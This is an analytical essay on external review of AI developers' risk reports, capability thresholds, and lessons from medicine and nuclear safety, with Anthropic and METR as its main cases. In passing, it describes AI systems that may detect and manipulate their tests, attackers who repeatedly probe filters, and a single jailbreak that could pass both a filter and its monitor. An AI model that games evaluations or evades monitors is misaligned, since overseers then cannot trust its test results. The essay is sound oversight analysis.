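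Reviews can also affect what a company publishes. In May, METR (2026) criticised the evidence on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. It then updated its review based on changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. METR published both reviews and explained the differences, so readers can see how its assessment changed.

METR's October review covered misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and its feedback did not change the reviewers' conclusions. The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, but called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

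Anthropic's veto therefore did not prevent harsh criticism, though a veto can make reviewers more cautious even if nobody uses it. Limited access was a more serious weakness. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could check its arguments but not whether the company had left something out. METR had a similar problem when it tested Mythos 5. METR's tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities, and it relied partly on limited information from Anthropic.

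For its November review of automated research, METR received the private risk report and extensive private data. Anthropic could redact confidential information, but METR could disclose the redactions and say whether any findings depended on the missing material. These terms are better because readers at least know what kind of evidence they cannot see. Anthropic redacted extensively on the grounds that the details could help competitors, which is plausible for data about research methods. But because of the redactions, readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence that METR itself considered ambiguous.

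Redactions sometimes matter less. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The pilot assessed the risk of agents operating without permission, a topic that may involve fewer trade secrets than the speed of research.

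Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR is independent enough for this work. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's rules exclude reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, or a family member, partner or housemate who works there, but they do not exclude reviewers who share a building with friends from the company.

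The ties have not been shown to affect METR's findings. In all three of its 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR criticised the company's evidence or its conclusion about a threshold, but agreed that the risk was probably low. We would expect this if the risk really was low, but also if the reviewers were willing to criticise an argument and reluctant to reject its conclusion. A second reviewer without these ties, working from the same private evidence, could help to distinguish these explanations.

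In September, Amodei promised to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, which a bank cannot do to a government regulator. Legal authority would fix that problem, but evaluators would still need a reliable way to tell whether a model was dangerous, and Cotra describes a lack of settled methods.

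OpenAI promises less, saying it will work with outside evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and if suitable evaluators are available. In its 2023 framework, the company promised independent audits of test results, but the forum critic says it ignored that promise. The critic calls the new wording weaker but more honest.

### The Trust, employees and changelogs

In April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, gained the power to request an outside review of a risk report and to approve the choice of reviewers. Without such a request, a review is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Trust can each decide that a report leaves out that much, so management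 cannot block that finding alone.

The Trust can demand a review of whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it cannot stop the company from moving the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Giving the Trust a veto over these changes would address threshold creep more directly.

Employees can also act as a check, since they know more than most outsiders. Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 of them, although before July it had promised to share them with all staff who had regular clearance. Employees can report violations anonymously, and Anthropic promises that their contracts will not stop them from raising safety concerns in public. But employees who own stock may benefit from a quick release.

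Published changelogs make it harder to move a threshold without anyone noticing. Stelling and colleagues argue that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a weaker promise. Anthropic keeps such a record but decides what to mention in it. The entry for version 3.0, the largest rewrite, is two sentences long and refers readers to a separate explanation. A redline is more reliable because it marks every word the company added or deleted, including changes the company did not explain.

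## What transfers from medicine and what does not

Medical evidence suggests three warnings for AI developers. A correct finding may prevent no harm, a test score may be a poor guide to real danger, and a cut-off may move without good reason. The argument for applying these warnings to AI has five premises:

1. Doctors and AI developers make the same kind of decision: they measure something, compare it with a cut-off, and take a costly precaution if the result is above it.
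2. Both can learn from many similar cases with known outcomes how often a cut-off leads to mistakes.
3. In both fields, the harm of a missed danger and the harm of an unnecessary precaution fall on the same people.
4. The link between the measurement and the harm stays the same from one test to the next.
5. Both can reverse a decision that turns out to be wrong.

Therefore, developers should expect overdiagnosis, misleading proxies and threshold creep about as often as doctors do, and medicine's remedies should work for them.

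Premise 1 is close enough to true to show on its own that the three problems can occur in AI. How common they are and whether medicine's remedies would help depend on the other four premises, all of which are at least partly false.

### Few models and no catastrophes

Premise 2, about learning from many similar cases, fails for whole models. Doctors can compare tens of thousands of diagnoses with later deaths. Bandovas and colleagues report calculations that 14% to 33% of people diagnosed with high blood pressure under British or European guidelines are overdiagnosed. Nobody can make such a calculation for AI. If ten models had crossed a threshold and none had led to a catastrophe, the share of such models that lead to one could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

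Medical figures on overdiagnosis are weak evidence about the rate in AI. For example, the estimate that 80% of people newly diagnosed with hypertension in 2017 would not benefit can't be used to infer what share of restricted AI models are harmless.

Medicine's warning about surrogates is more serious for AI, and its remedy is harder to use, because researchers cannot check a biology test against biological attacks. This kind of check is easier when they test AI models as doctors. abliu (2025), in notes for a journal club at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describes a study in which OpenAI's o1 model diagnosed real emergency patients. It gave the exact or a very close diagnosis in 66% to 80% of cases, depending on the stage of care, which was similar to its results on written cases. Diagnosing a patient from a written case is much closer to a doctor's work than answering questions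 about viruses is to building a weapon.

Medicine's statistical methods work well for questions about people or requests rather than whole models, because developers have plenty of cases to study. They can randomly assign volunteers to work with or without AI, as in a drug trial. They also handle millions of requests, so they can estimate how often a filter wrongly blocks a biologist if experts review a sample of the blocked requests.

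### Who bears the harm

Patients suffer most of the harm when a doctor misses their high blood pressure, and they also suffer the side effects when a doctor prescribes a drug they don't need. Doctors can therefore let patients decide how much risk to accept. The victims of a biological attack involving an AI model would have no such choice, and many might never have used the model.

Premise 3 is therefore false, which weakens the case against overdiagnosis. That case is strongest when a precaution harms the person it is applied to and brings them no benefit. Blood donation is a closer comparison for AI evaluations. Blood banks discard donations that react to a sensitive first test for HIV, even though most of these results in low-risk donors are false positives. A missed infection would harm the recipient, while the donor loses very little if the blood is discarded.

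A biologist may lose more when a filter blocks their work than a rejected donor does. Unnecessary safeguards can also hurt outsiders, such as patients who may need a drug the blocked work could have produced. Developers still have to weigh the two harms, but they cannot leave the choice to their customers as a doctor can leave it to a patient.

Most of the medical panels in the 2013 study widened their disease definitions, whereas AI developers have a financial reason to narrow their definitions of dangerous capability. The medical evidence is therefore a reason to watch for threshold creep in AI, but not to expect it in the same direction.

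### Attackers who adapt

Changing the definition of cancer does not change how a tumour grows, but attackers can adapt to a developer's safeguards. They can read its policy, try different ways around its filters, or switch to another company's model. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

Average results can be misleading. A drug that worked for 99% of patients would be excellent, but if a filter stops 99% of attempts to get past it, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

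Attackers and AI systems can adapt, which mainly weakens conclusions about surrogates. Doctors came to trust HIV viral load as a surrogate because it predicted illness in trial after trial. A test that predicted how well a filter would stop last year's attackers may fail this year because attackers have learned new methods. The nearest medical parallel is antibiotic resistance, which forces doctors to keep checking whether bacteria still respond to a drug that used to work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) says the company cannot guarantee its protections against "continually adaptive attackers". It adds that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, which blood samples cannot do.

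Adaptation also makes a period without incidents weaker evidence of overdiagnosis, because people who had no use for a weak model may become interested in a stronger one.

### Capabilities that grow between tests

Blood pressure usually changes over years, but a developer's best model may be far more capable after six months. Even an unchanged model can do more once users build better tools for it. Anthropic's 2024 policy therefore required a full reassessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of other improvements. Effective compute is a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms.

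Suppose, for illustration, that the uplift in Anthropic's planning trial doubled every six months. It would rise from 2.8, the company's limit for acceptable risk, to 5, its level for significant additional risk, in about five months. If safeguards took eight months to build, Anthropic would have to start building them when the uplift was only about 2 to have them ready by the time it reached 5.

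Overdiagnosis is less objectionable in AI than in medicine because AI capabilities are growing. Safeguarding a harmless model can prepare its developer for a dangerous successor, whereas treating a healthy patient does nothing for the next one. This was one of Anthropic's reasons for applying safeguards to Claude Opus 4 early. Preparation is a stronger reason to build and test safeguards than to keep them on a model that never needed them.

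Frequent changes to thresholds are also more reasonable, and so less suspicious, in AI than in medicine, because AI models and the other tools available to attackers change every few months. A threshold from 2023 may be out of date by 2026. The human body hardly changed between 1997 and 2017, so a new definition of hypertension needed new evidence about treatment. An AI developer still has to explain why a new threshold is better.

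*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes thresholds based on "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills that a model must have before it can have a dangerous one. These thresholds would give earlier warning, and because standards bodies would define them for the whole industry, no company could move one by itself. It is difficult to choose skills that are truly necessary, since a model might reach the same result without them.

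### Releases that nobody can undo

A surgeon cannot put back a thyroid, but a doctor can stop an unnecessary drug, and AI developers can usually lift a precaution in the same way. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had cut the number of blocks by about 85% by early August. But if someone had published or stolen the model's weights, Anthropic could not have added protections to the copies.

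Premise 5 therefore holds for most precautions but not for every release. This limits what developers can learn from the accelerated approval of drugs. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can release it on provisional evidence and restrict it later, but one that publishes the weights needs its evidence before release.

It also makes the direction of threshold creep more important than in medicine. If a threshold is too low, users lose time and money until the developer raises it, but if it is too high, a single release may do lasting damage. Caution can also cause permanent losses, for example by delaying a vaccine until after an outbreak, but most are easier to repair than the damage from a leak.

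### How nuclear engineers handle rare disasters

Nuclear engineers also have too few disasters to learn from by counting them. They break a possible accident into steps and estimate the probability of each one from tests and operating records. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reactor loses outside power once every ten years. Each of its two backup generators fails one time in 50, and if both fail, there is a one in ten chance that staff cannot restore power before the core overheats. The yearly probability of an accident is

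1/10 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 1/250,000.

The calculation assumes that the generators fail independently. If anything that disables one also disables the other, the probability rises to 1 in 5,000. In 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its backup generators.

Nuclear engineering's approach handles rare disasters better than medicine's because engineers can measure how often a generator fails without waiting for a meltdown. They can also treat small failures as warnings and look for the same weakness at other plants. AI developers could study their own near misses the same way, including the break-in at Hugging Face and Anthropic's eleven months without filters on its contractor platforms.

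Anthropic's estimate for novel weapons also multiplies the probabilities of several steps, but those probabilities are much less certain because Anthropic cannot test a terrorist group the way engineers test a generator. The method is more promising for a developer's own safeguards, because staff can test each layer. They would also need to test the layers together. A single jailbreak might get past both a filter and the monitor meant to catch its mistakes, because both are language models.

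Nuclear safety is less helpful in other ways. A generator's failure is not timed to do the most harm, but an attacker may look for the combination of failures that engineers thought unlikely. Medicine also has much more evidence about the harm unnecessary precautions can do.

### A checklist for changing a definition

Developers can use medicine's procedure for changing a definition, though not its error rates. The procedure mostly requires a committee to write down what it knows. *Guidance for modifying the definition of diseases* (Doust, Vandvik and colleagues, 2017) provides a checklist for such decisions because medical panels had no guidelines for them. The 13-member working group, which included people from the World Health Organization and from networks of guideline developers, found 12 possible issues in the literature and reduced them to eight items through several rounds of discussion.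 It illustrated the checklist with a proposed change to the definition of diabetes in pregnancy.

The last column of the table suggests a counterpart for AI.

| Item | Question for a medical panel | Counterpart for a capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Definition | How do the old and new definitions differ? | The same question |
| 2. Number affected | How will the change affect how common the disease is? | Which current and expected models change category, and how many users does this affect? |
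| 3. Trigger | Why is the panel considering a change? | The same question |
| 4. Prognostic ability | Does the new definition predict important outcomes better than the old one? | None for catastrophes, because there are no outcomes to predict |
| 5. Precision and accuracy | Do doctors reach the same diagnosis each time, and is it correct? | Do evaluators agree with each other? Accuracy mostly has no counterpart, for lack of a reference standard |
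| 6. Benefit | What do patients gain if their diagnosis changes? | What do users or the public gain if a model changes category? |
| 7. Harm | What harm comes to those patients? | What risk or lost work does the change cause? |
| 8. Net effect | Do the benefits outweigh the harms? | The same question, with rough estimates in place of trial results |

*A review of changes to the attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder age of onset* (Sanders, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) shows what the checklist can reveal. In 2013, the main American manual of psychiatric diagnosis raised the age by which ADHD symptoms must appear from 7 to 12 and dropped the requirement that these early symptoms cause impairment.

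The committee's estimate of the number affected came from one study of 2,322 British twins, in which 66 qualified under the old age limit and only two more under the new one. The study did not examine the removal of the impairment rule, which could have had a much larger effect. The committee also had no evidence about the benefits and harms for children who would qualify only under the new rules. Two of the researchers, Jenny Doust and Paul Glasziou, had helped to write the checklist, so this was not an independent test of its value, though others can easily check that the evidence was missing.

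### Applying the checklist to Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold

Anthropic's May 2026 revision raised the level of help a model must provide to meet the threshold, from significant help to replacing a scarce specialist, but lowered the amount of damage the weapon must be able to do.

Anthropic described the change well. It published a redline and, two days after the new text took effect, printed both wordings side by side in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8. In the card, Anthropic called the change a clarification because its past arguments for placing models below the old threshold would also place them below the new one. This assurance is useful, because the new wording's lower level of damage could have brought in models that the old wording left out. But those arguments would also hold for any threshold that was harder to reach than the old one. To show that the two wordings are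 equivalent, Anthropic would also have to argue that any model below the new threshold would have been below the old one.

Critics do not accept that the change was a clarification. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* (2026) calls it a revision that raises the bar. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), describes the new threshold as strictly harder to cross, but overlooks its lower level of damage.

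The only reason Anthropic gives for the revision in its changelog is that the new wording better tracks the threat. It does not identify a test result or model that triggered the change. Anthropic returned to the subject in a section of its August Risk Report, but Doust and colleagues wanted panels to document a change before introducing it.

The number of models affected should be the easiest item for a developer, because it can rate each model under both the old and new wordings. Claude Mythos 5 is the obvious model to check. In June, Anthropic placed it below the new threshold but near the border, and thought it could probably speed up expert teams developing novel biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". That sounds much like the significant help described in the old threshold, so Mythos 5 may have crossed it, but Anthropic rated the model only under the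 new wording in its summary.

Nobody can yet test whether the new threshold predicts catastrophes better, but researchers could examine its main assumption, that a lack of leading specialists prevents groups from developing these weapons. Mowshowitz doubts that this is the only important obstacle. Historical weapons programmes might offer some evidence, if the records show whether they failed for lack of a specialist or for another reason.

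Anthropic has published more evidence on precision. For Mythos 5, it ran a harmless exercise with six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI models. The teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams with general biologists outscored all three teams with plant-disease specialists. In September, Anthropic reported a similar exercise with five teams and the newer Claude Mythos 5.1. The specialists scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. The model may have closed most of the gap in expertise between generalists and specialists. But with so few teams, a small difference in skill or luck could have changed the order, and there was no comparison group without the model.

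Individual ratings varied even more. On a scale from 0 to 4 for how much Mythos 5.1 helped, one chemist chose 0, while two others gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. The experts were rating scenarios they had developed with the model, so they may have disagreed because they used it differently. Having several experts grade the same conversations would show whether they also judge the same help differently, just as researchers ask several doctors to assess the same patient. Pistillo cites a British government recommendation that observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has met a threshold. More consistent grading would be especially useful because, as MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) points out, Anthropic's decision relied heavily on evaluations that take a lot of human work.

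What Anthropic published with the change was weakest on the items about benefit, harm and net effect. Neither the changelog nor the explanation in the Opus 4.8 system card estimates how much risk the higher threshold would allow or what users would gain from it. In June, Anthropic judged the total risk from novel weapons to be low but higher than for any previous model. It also thought that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's unprotected biology capabilities, for example by stealing its weights. These disclosures are important, but they concern the model rather than the effect of changing the definition.

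That effect has probably been small so far, because Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos 5's biology capabilities anyway. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes strong biology safeguards on the newest public model too. To complete the checklist, Anthropic could list the protections it would be free to drop for a model between the two thresholds. It could then estimate how much risk dropping them would add and how many legitimate requests it would unblock.

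The checklist would still miss some changes. *Potential consequences of changing disease classifications* identifies three ways a disease can change: a new formal definition, a new test, or a shift in the threshold that doctors apply in practice. AI evaluations can change in the same ways. In September, Anthropic said it intended to retire a test of whether models can design DNA that evades DNA manufacturers' safety checks, which it can do without publishing a new version of its policy. Developers could complete the same eight items whenever they replace an important test or start treating borderline results differently.
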